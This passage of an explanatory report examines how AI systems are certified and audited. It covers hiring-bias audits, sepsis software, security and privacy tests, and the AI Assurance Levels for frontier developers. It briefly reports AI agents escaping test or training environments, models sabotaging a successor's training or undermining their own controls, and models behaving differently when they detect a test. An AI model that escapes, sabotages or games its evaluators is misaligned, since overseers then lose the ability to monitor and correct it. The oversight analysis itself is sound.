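The auditors could also check whether the fixes match the causes. The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works, and it is changing how it trains its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes safeguards the company had already introduced after earlier incidents, including a classifier that blocks a model's action when the model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access. In the Philadelphia case, the model was supposed to be online and filled in an ordinary form, so a classifier looking for those signs could easily have missed the problem.

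The delay in telling the police is harder for an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor to deal with. The standard's control on incidents calls for a plan to inform users of an AI system, and the Philadelphia police were not using Claude. Another control covers reporting to other interested parties, but leaves the company to determine its obligations. A company whose plan covered only its customers might therefore pass the audit, even if outsiders affected by its tests were not told for months.

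## Checking different kinds of risk

Each kind of harm needs its own tests and experts. An auditor who can trace an untested update through a company's records may not be able to judge whether a hospital's software endangers patients or a hiring program discriminates. An assessor who is short of time may also leave some kinds of harm unchecked. The team in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* checked its emotion recognition system for reliability and fairness, two of the six dimensions in the Fraunhofer catalogue, but had no time to check others that it had also rated as medium risks.

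### Physical injury

Safety assessors begin with hazards, the possible sources of injury or illness. For each hazard, they estimate how often the system fails, how often a safeguard stops the failure from harming anyone, and how serious the harm would otherwise be.

One example is software that warns hospitals about sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill if treatment comes late. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an evaluation in the journal JAMA Internal Medicine of a widely used program from Epic, a medical records software company, covering 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the alert threshold they examined, the program missed 67% of sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic has since revised the program.

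A missed case need not cause an injury, because doctors may recognise the sepsis themselves. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 sepsis patients a year and its doctors, without software, recognise 200 of them too late. The hospital then installs a program that misses 670. If the doctors respond to every alert and stay just as watchful with everyone else, they will be late with 20% of the 670, or 134 patients, so the program spares 66 patients a delay. But if the absence of an alert reassures them and they are late with 30% of the 670, 201 patients get late treatment and the benefit disappears, even though the program's failure rate is the same.

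A laboratory can use old patient records to measure how often a sepsis-warning program misses cases. To find out how doctors react, the assessor has to watch the program in use or study how often staff ignored its alerts. The work requires a statistician, someone who treats sepsis, and someone who knows how people respond to alarms. No test can show that the list of hazards is complete, so the assessor should also ask doctors outside the company which hazards are missing.

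A certificate can include a strong claim about a common failure in stated conditions, such as the share of sepsis cases a program misses on adult wards. The claim is weaker for rarer failures, and it may not hold in another hospital. For example, Epic's own figures for its sepsis program were considerably better than those from Michigan.

### Two measures of discrimination

Discrimination can keep people from getting a job, a loan or entry to a stadium because of their sex, race or another characteristic that the law protects. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and a program recommends some of them for interviews. Everyone it recommends is qualified.

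| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 80 | 28 |
| Recommended | 60 | 21 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 21% |
| Share of qualified applicants recommended | 75% | 75% |

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, here 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7. American agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb rather than the legal test for discrimination.

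With few applicants, a low ratio can also arise by chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore count a low ratio as adverse impact only if the gap is also statistically significant. For the example, their test gives:

p̂ = (60 + 21) / 300 = 0.27

z = (0.30 − 0.21) / √(0.27 × 0.73 × (1/200 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.66

The gap could well be due to chance, because z is below 1.96, the threshold for significance. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, z would be about 5.2.

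The program looks fair if the employer compares only qualified applicants, since it recommends 75% of them in each group. To reach an impact ratio of 0.8, it would have to recommend 24 women. If the three extra women were all qualified, a qualified woman would have an 86% chance of an interview, compared with 75% for a qualified man. Better software would not remove the conflict, because even a program that recommended every qualified applicant and nobody else would have a ratio of 0.7.

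Which measure deserves more weight depends partly on how the employer decided who was qualified. If it used managers' ratings of past employees, and the managers underrated women, there might really be 40 qualified women, and the program would have found only about half of them. Testing on more data rated the same way would repeat the error. The assessor needs people who know the job and people who know employment law.

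Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, describe the same kind of dispute over COMPAS, which was biased on one measure of fairness and fair on another. They also warn that averages can hide a badly served group. Suppose the stadium system flags 0.05% of innocent visitors in seven equally large groups and 0.4% in an eighth. The average is about 0.09%, within the company's limit, but innocent people in the eighth group are eight times as likely to face a steward as those in the others. Comparing the best and worst groups would expose this, but Gornet and Maxwell point out that a slight change in the test can completely change the result of such a comparison. The certification body should therefore ask for each group's rate and its uncertainty.

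### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has banned employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two, but the law sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 may keep using it, although other discrimination laws still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules also largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

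A few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students act as job seekers and look for audit results, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Across 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

Despite these low numbers, the other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer should have had one. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions,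 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors told the researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold poor results, because a low ratio is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue them, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

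Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier result because each audit contains many ratios. A more serious problem was that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 20 more people had applied in the hiring example without stating their sex. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 21/120 (none selected) to 41/120 (all selected), and its ratio to the men's rate anywhere from 0.58 to 1.14. Gerchick and colleagues accept that missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group, but an audit that omits many people can easily miss a disparity. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator, so it could not show how the tool treats applicants.

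The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Pooling can hide adverse impact in individual positions, as Bommasani and colleagues found when they studied about 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics had screened for 156 employers by having applicants play online games. In the pooled data, every racial group's ratio was above 0.8. When they analysed each position separately, 10.6% of the positions they could test showed adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions attracted about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. They compare this to a program that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but has equal selection rates overall.

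In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department mostly waited for complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

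The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a more aggressive commissioner, more staff and a research division. The paper also advises companies to list their hiring tools.

Nobody can tell from these audits whether the law has reduced discrimination. The law's record is a strong argument against letting companies decide whether they need an audit, but a weaker one against compulsory audits in general. A clearer scope and a public register of audits would fix some of the faults, and measuring each position separately, as Bommasani and colleagues propose, would fix another.

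### The dispute over certifying rights

The AI Act uses the CE marking for rights as well as safety, and Gornet and Maxwell argue that this cannot work. A product standard can set how much heat a door must withstand. A similar threshold for fairness would set an acceptable level of discrimination, which the law does not allow a standards committee to decide. A judge has to decide whether somebody has violated a right, because the answer depends on the circumstances.

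The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on a right to be proportionate and to respect the essence of that right, as *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) explains. Suppose a stadium operator scans 40,000 faces to find ten banned people. If the ten have attacked other fans, and stewards have failed to keep them out, a court might accept the scanning. It would probably be much less willing to accept it if they were banned for reselling tickets. The software and its error rates would be the same in both cases, so laboratory tests could not settle whether the scanning is proportionate.

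*The EU AI Act*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, goes further and argues that training data are biased because society is biased, so the problem will return however often developers clean the data. Even if that is true, a test can still show that one hiring program treats women much worse than another, and an employer can act on the difference.

Another objection to borrowing procedures from product safety is practical. Jacobs and colleagues point out that checks designed to find faults in physical production may not detect when an AI system becomes more biased through feedback from its own use.

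According to *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), some people who write standards think rights are outside their job, while others want developers to build rights into AI systems from the start. Gornet and Maxwell take a middle position. They think a standard can define ways to measure fairness and describe how to assess a system's effects on people, but should not decide which measure matters or set the acceptable score.

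This seems broadly right, but a standard should also require companies to report several measures, because a company that can choose one will probably choose the most flattering. The standard could also use a threshold to start an investigation, as the four-fifths rule does, instead of to end one. For example, an employer whose ratio for any job fell below 0.8 would have to explain why and look for a less harmful way to choose applicants.

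A certificate for the hiring program could then state that an auditor measured the ratios for each job, that the employer tells applicants about the program, and that a rejected applicant can ask for a person to review the decision. An auditor can check each of these claims. The certificate should not state that the program does not discriminate.

Courts would still have to decide whether the employer can justify the remaining differences. Regulators would need the power to demand data from employers without a certificate, because rejected applicants see only their own results.

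### Cybersecurity

A random sample cannot show how well a system withstands attackers, who look for its weak points and learn from failed attempts. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences for language models and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

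A fixed list of attacks is therefore a weak test. It is better to give skilled testers the design documents, let them change their methods as they go and record how long they spent trying. At the stadium, they might print patterned glasses that make the software mistake a banned visitor for somebody else, or use a stolen password to delete a photograph from the watchlist. The team needs machine learning specialists for the glasses and ordinary security testers for the password. Company records can show who is allowed to change the watchlist and how quickly engineers fix reported flaws.

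The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 provides for certificates at three levels of assurance:

- **Basic** covers known basic risks. The assessor must at least review the technical documentation, and a scheme may let the company assess itself.
- **Substantial** also covers attackers with limited skills and resources. The assessor must look for publicly known vulnerabilities and test whether the security functions work.
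- **High** covers state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources, so the assessor must also try to break in.

The levels describe how hard the assessors looked for weaknesses. They are not failure rates.

The first scheme under this law, known as EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and offers only the two upper levels. A laboratory examines and attacks the product, and a certification body then reviews the laboratory's report and decides whether to certify the product. Separating the two jobs helps because the laboratory's engineers may work with the developer for months and become too sympathetic. A certifier that reads reports from several laboratories can also notice if one of them rarely finds problems. At the high level, a national authority issues the certificate itself or authorises another body to do so.

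Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a high-risk system with one of these certificates is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements that the certificate covers, if the Official Journal lists the scheme. These requirements include protection against poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool a model. EUCC builds on criteria for IT products such as chips and smart cards, so the stadium company should check what its certificate covers. A certificate that covers only who can log in to the list of banned people would not create a presumption that the system is protected against patterned glasses designed to fool it.

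Even a good certificate can show only that testers with certain skills, access and time did not find a serious weakness. Someone may publish a new attack the day after the certificate is issued.

### Privacy

The stadium system affects the privacy of the visitors it scans, the people on the list, and the people in the training photographs, who may never have been to the stadium.

Some promises are easy to test. If the operator says it deletes the photographs of unflagged visitors within a minute, a tester can walk through the gate and search the servers a minute later. But a data protection lawyer would have to judge whether the operator has a legal basis for scanning visitors at all.

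Certificates under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) cover the processing of personal data, such as the operator's handling of visitors' photographs, but not software by itself. A certificate lasts up to three years and does not reduce the operator's legal responsibility. In October 2022, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, approved Europrivacy as the first such seal for the whole EU.

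An audit of data handling can miss information that a model has memorised. To test a language model for this, Carlini and colleagues proposed in *The Secret Sharer* (2019) that developers add an invented secret to the training text, such as a sentence with a six-digit locker code. After training, the tester ranks all the possible codes by the probability the model gives them and calculates:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the real code)

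There are a million possible codes. If the real one ranks first, its exposure is about 20, and the model has memorised it. If it ranks 500,000th, its exposure is 1, about what a tester would expect from a model that never saw the code.

With the face matcher, a tester can try to work out from its scores whether a certain person's photograph was in the training data. A failed attempt shows only that this particular attack did not work. A company can make a stronger claim if it trained the model with differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to limit how much any one record can affect the result. The limit depends on a number called ε. Leaving aside a small extra term, it guarantees that:

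share of training members correctly identified ≤ e^ε × share of outsiders wrongly identified

With ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly identifies 1% of outsiders as being in the training data can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of the people who are in it. With ε = 8, the formula gives a limit far above 100%, which is no use. A certificate should therefore state ε and whether the guarantee covers a whole person or one photograph. A guarantee for one photograph is much weaker for somebody who appears in ten. The added noise usually makes the model less accurate, so the company may have to choose between protecting the people in its training data and stopping fewer innocent visitors.

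The table compares what an assessor can establish about each kind of risk.

| Risk | What tests can measure | What needs records, observation or judgement | Who is needed | Strongest reasonable claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | How often the system fails in stated conditions | Missing hazards; how people react to alerts | Safety engineers, statisticians and specialists such as doctors | The failure rate is below a stated limit in these conditions |
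| Discrimination and other rights | Selection and error rates for each group | Whether the data are fair; whether a difference or a limit on a right is justified | Statisticians, lawyers and people who know the job or setting | The company measured these rates and took these steps |
| Cybersecurity | Whether skilled testers can break in | Who has access; how quickly the company fixes flaws | Security testers and machine learning specialists | Testers with stated skills, access and time found no serious weakness |
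| Privacy | Whether data are deleted; whether known attacks reveal training data | Legal basis, purpose and retention period | Data protection lawyers and privacy engineers | These data practices meet the criteria; with differential privacy, leakage from the model has a stated limit |

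## Auditing developers of the most capable models

The strongest claims an assessor can make about a sepsis program or a hiring program are all about a specific use. A general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, has no single use, and nobody can draw a random sample of everything people might ask it. A certification body could certify that the model correctly answers 98% of a set of customer service questions, but a hospital would learn almost nothing from that result.

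Companies that build products on the model can still apply for a certificate for each product. But some of the worst dangers are not specific to any one product. Someone could use the model to prepare a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A thief who copied the model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. The model could also escape the developer's control during internal use, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor.

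How likely these things are depends on the developer's conduct as well as the model, so some researchers want audits to cover the whole company.

### The case for auditing the company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits for developers of "frontier" AI, which it defines as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best. Outside auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Several of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they stand to benefit from more auditing.

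They mainly argue that an accurate audit of one system can still lead to wrong conclusions about the company. A developer usually has many models, and its public chatbot may be much safer than a stronger model that its engineers use internally with fewer restrictions. Settings also change after a test, such as when the company gives a model a new tool. Parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may do the work if a user splits it into innocent-looking steps. A company can also protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

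Auditors would look at the company's models, its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions. Hardware records can reveal work that nobody mentioned. If a company has 100,000 chips and can explain what it did with only 90,000 of them last year, the auditor should ask whether the other 10,000 trained a model that is missing from its list of models.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, makes a similar case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It points out that outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the incident involving OpenAI and the platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

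This is a good argument for adding company audits to model tests, but not for replacing the tests, since a careful company can still build a dangerous model.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the company is. For example, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

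| Level | Duration | Access | What could still escape the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents and interviews | Anything the company hides; abilities that are hard to bring out; other systems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some access to the insides of important models; full safety documents; samples of training records; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
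| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data, decisions and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion or tampered chips |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Unknown ways of cheating or unknown flaws in cryptography |

At AAL-1, the auditors mostly believe what the company tells them. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing one system found no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This conclusion goes out of date quickly and covers little beyond that system.

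At AAL-2, the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and compare release decisions with the company's written policy. They can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but they still assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

An AAL-3 audit gives auditors access to all of the company's activities, and someone other than the company must pay them. The auditors monitor training runs and releases as they happen, and the certification automatically weakens when something important changes. A government that expected the company to cheat whenever it could would still not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high.

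AAL-4 is meant for situations with that kind of distrust. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 may eventually be needed to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for companies that train such models. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the best models. The minimum is weak, though, because an AAL-1 audit covers one system and provides hardly any evidence about theft or internal use, which are the main reasons to audit the company.

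Audits at the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, aren't possible yet. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. The hardest problem for auditors is knowing that they have seen everything that matters. An employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and an engineer can switch off a safeguard with a small change. To rule out such acts, auditors would need computing records that the company cannot falsify, chips that produce proof of what software they ran, and logging tools whose code mathematicians have verified. They would also take some chips apart to look for tampering, and several independent teams would have to check the same company.

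### How much access assessors need

An assessor with "black-box" access can only send the model questions and read its answers. "White-box" access includes the weights and the calculations inside the model, and usually permission to modify it. "Grey-box" access lies between the two, for example when the assessor also sees the probability of each possible next word. Assessors have to request access to documents, staff and training records separately.

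*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that a rigorous audit requires more than asking a model questions and reading its answers. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, for example, the assessor cannot tell from the refusal whether it is able to. With white-box access, the assessor can train the model a little further so that it stops refusing, and ask again. If it then gives a good explanation, someone who stole the weights could get one too.

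White-box access also speeds up the search for weaknesses, because the assessor can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the answer. An assessor with black-box access has to use trial and error. White-box access can also help the developer fix a failure by showing which part of the model caused it. Assessors can use documents and training records to check other things, such as whether the company trained the model on the test questions or left out its worst results.

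A tester who can only send queries has the same access as an ordinary user, but has a few weeks, while users have as long as the product is on sale. The tester needs better tools to make up for this. Queries are usually enough to check a claim about common errors, such as how often a chatbot gives customers the wrong opening hours, but claims about the worst that a model could do need deeper access. Even white-box access cannot prove that a dangerous ability is absent, because nobody can yet read a model's weights and list everything it can do.

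### Protecting trade secrets and stolen-model risks

Companies have reasonable grounds for refusing to hand over their models. The weights may have cost a great deal to train, and every additional copy increases the risk of theft. Auditors who work for several developers could also carry ideas from one to another.

The simplest way to protect a company's confidential information during an audit is to have the auditors work at its offices, on devices it monitors, with each auditor seeing only the part they need. Brundage and colleagues compare this to company takeovers, in which a separate team examines a rival's confidential files but takes no part in decisions where they could be misused. Auditors also need to keep their test questions from the company, which could otherwise train its next model on them.

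A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip, can run the auditor's test on the company's model without showing the auditor the model or the company the test. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Cryptography offers another way to check a secret model. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince somebody that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, express the statement as:

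C(x, w) = y

Here C is the calculation, x the public input, y the public output and w the secret. If x is an auditor's question and w contains the model's weights, the company can prove that its approved model gave the answer y. The auditor never sees the weights but needs a digital fingerprint of the approved model, because otherwise the company could use another model that gives a convenient answer.

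Such proofs take a lot of computing. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested their method on models for tables of data and on MobileNet-v2, an image recognition model many thousands of times smaller than the largest language models. They also discuss reducing the computing by producing proofs for only a random sample of answers. If a company secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, checking 300 randomly chosen answers would expose this about 95% of the time. The same check would almost always miss a substitution that affected one answer in a million.

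Even a perfect proof covers only the calculation someone chose to check. It can confirm that a model refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests, if the calculation includes the method for recognising a refusal, but it cannot show that those were the right requests, that 99% is good enough, that the company has no other model, or whether a manager would delay a profitable release after a bad result. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore treat the proofs as evidence for an auditor, who still has to decide whether the company complies with the law.

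### What the law requires in late 2026

No law in the EU, California or New York requires developers of the most capable models to obtain a certificate. The AI Act comes closest to requiring an outside assessment. It imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These providers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, but they may do this themselves.

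The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further by requiring companies that sign its safety chapter to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to testing by their own staff. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it can leave models without independent testing.

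The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code also requires a provider to assign people to oversee risks, own them, support and monitor the work, and provide assurance that it is sound. An outside auditor could use this division to find out who approved a release and who was supposed to challenge the decision.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model through an interface or its source code. It can order a provider to reduce a serious risk or take a model off the market, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers when it sees a reason to investigate,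 whereas a certification body examines every applicant. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models in research and development that are not yet on the market, although some of the dangers of internal use arise at that stage.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use more directly. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ calculations must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe any use of outside assessors but are not required to hire them. They must also regularly summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

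New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, takes a similar approach. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident. It doesn't require an independent audit either, so both states depend heavily on what developers write about themselves. The federal FRONTIER Act would change this, but Congress has not passed it.

Brundage and colleagues found that the EU code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security. The two state laws fully cover only information security, and neither covers harms such as emotional dependence.

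### What outside assessors do now

Government institutes test some models before release. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have found safety problems that developers then fixed. A few developers have given government institutes deeper access, for example to a model's written reasoning or internal documents.

When Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field in December 2025, private evaluators usually had the same access as ordinary users, tested a model once and seldom looked at the company that built it. Some developers' reports did not name the evaluators. One of the better evaluations was METR's review of Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

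In September 2026, leading developers promised outsiders access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as how much AI research the company's AI does by itself.

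OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside the company looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller project, in which the research organisation's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's own tests for deception and similar problems.

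These projects resemble AAL-2 in that the assessors work inside the company and can look beyond the finished model, but each covers only a small part of the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not provided the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. On 4 December, EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that OpenAI had narrowed the project, and that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

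We know about the limits partly because OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions of its work. Every assessor should ask for this right. A report that finds no sabotage is much less reassuring if readers learn which systems the assessors could not examine.

The projects are still far from certification. The assessors have no common standard to apply and no accreditation for this work. They can publish criticism, but they do not issue a certificate that they could withdraw, and OpenAI can release a model without their approval. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

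### Objections to frontier audits

Brundage and colleagues concede that there are no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for what a developer must achieve to pass an audit, and that current laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy without setting a standard for it. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own policy, but this favours companies that promise little. Suppose one developer promises to stop training if its model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, and another promises to "consider additional measures". The second developer will find it much easier to pass. Until there are common criteria, the auditor should publish the promises alongside the findings and say when they are too weak.

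Few people can do the work, also. Apollo's project needs six people for four months to study one kind of risk at one company. If an audit of each of the four risk categories took as much effort, auditing five developers at once would occupy 120 people. Some would need rare combinations of skills, such as biology and machine learning. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, letting specialists work under a lead auditor, and protecting auditors from lawsuits over honest findings. These measures would help, but a law requiring AAL-2 audits everywhere next year would probably produce many bad audits.

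Bad audits could be worse than none if people trust them. A company can easily turn a finding of "no evidence of dangerous abilities in a three-week test" into "independently tested and safe" in an advertisement. The risk is greater when the model may detect that it is being tested, or when the auditor hopes the company will hire it again. Stating the assurance level probably helps only readers who know what AAL-1 means. Auditors should also state in the report, in ordinary words, what they did not see, and the report should expire when the model or its safeguards change significantly.

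The last objection is that audits delay releases. An audit that takes months could hold back a useful model, such as one that finds security flaws before criminals do, and a developer that waits may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. But auditors can do much of the work before a new model is ready, by examining the developer's security and decision-making once or twice a year and then checking only what has changed before a release. Some delay is also intended, because audits can protect people only if they can postpone a release.

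### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

In late November 2026, OpenAI published a proposal that could supply the missing thresholds. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would agree on a series of limits and have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

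OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words (or parts of words), where the model gave the word that actually came next a probability of pᵢ:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A better model gives the correct words higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains that publishing the company's scores helps competitors, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this.

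Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that this score has drawbacks as the basis for a limit and that a complete system of limits would have to make up for them. The score describes a model after its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things.

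That is a serious weakness if the score is the only limit. Two models with a perplexity of 8 could differ greatly in their ability to plan a cyberattack, but the rules would treat them alike. The score could still be one of several triggers for closer examination, together with tests of what the finished model can do.

An auditor could check the score fairly easily by running each company's model on the same secret text. The companies divide text into pieces differently, so the auditor would have to compare the loss per character instead of per piece. Establishing that each company submitted its best model is much harder, because it requires the complete computing records of an AAL-3 audit, which Brundage and colleagues did not expect before 2027.

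It is also unclear what would count as adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggests that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. An auditor could test this by hiding 200 forbidden actions in the records of an AI agent's work. If the company's monitors found 180 of them, somebody would still have to decide whether missing one in ten is acceptable. The models might also behave differently when they recognise a planted case.

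Constantin points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep careful developers from falling behind. It says it put itself at a real competitive disadvantage in September by pausing work on its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. This is a good reason for common limits but also a reason to expect cheating, because a company that secretly passed a limit would gain an advantage over those that stopped. The assessors now working at OpenAI could help check its compliance, but only if OpenAI could not narrow their access when it approached the limit.

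## Combining tests and audits into one decision

A certification body can end up with an excellent test report, a list of missing records and a lawyer's doubts about the same system. It has to check every requirement separately rather than average the findings, because doing well on one requirement, such as accuracy, doesn't make up for failing another, such as record-keeping. It then has to consider whether the findings fit together.

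### From findings to a decision

ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, separates evaluation from the certification decision. Evaluators run or commission the tests and audits. Someone who took no part in the evaluation then reviews the file, and either the reviewer or another uninvolved person decides whether to certify. This separation guards against evaluators who have become too sympathetic to the company, and it helps catch gaps they may have missed in their own work.

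The reviewer should compare the test and audit reports. Suppose the laboratory tested the stadium software at one ground, and the auditors noted that engineers had spent the spring adjusting the software at that same ground. Both reports could be accurate, but the test result would probably overstate how well the software works at other grounds.

The certification body can then grant the certificate, refuse it or attach conditions. Some conditions narrow the certificate, for example to daytime matches, so that the evidence covers everything being certified. Accepting a promise to fix a fault later, for example by spring, is much riskier, because the certificate would be wrong until the fault is fixed.

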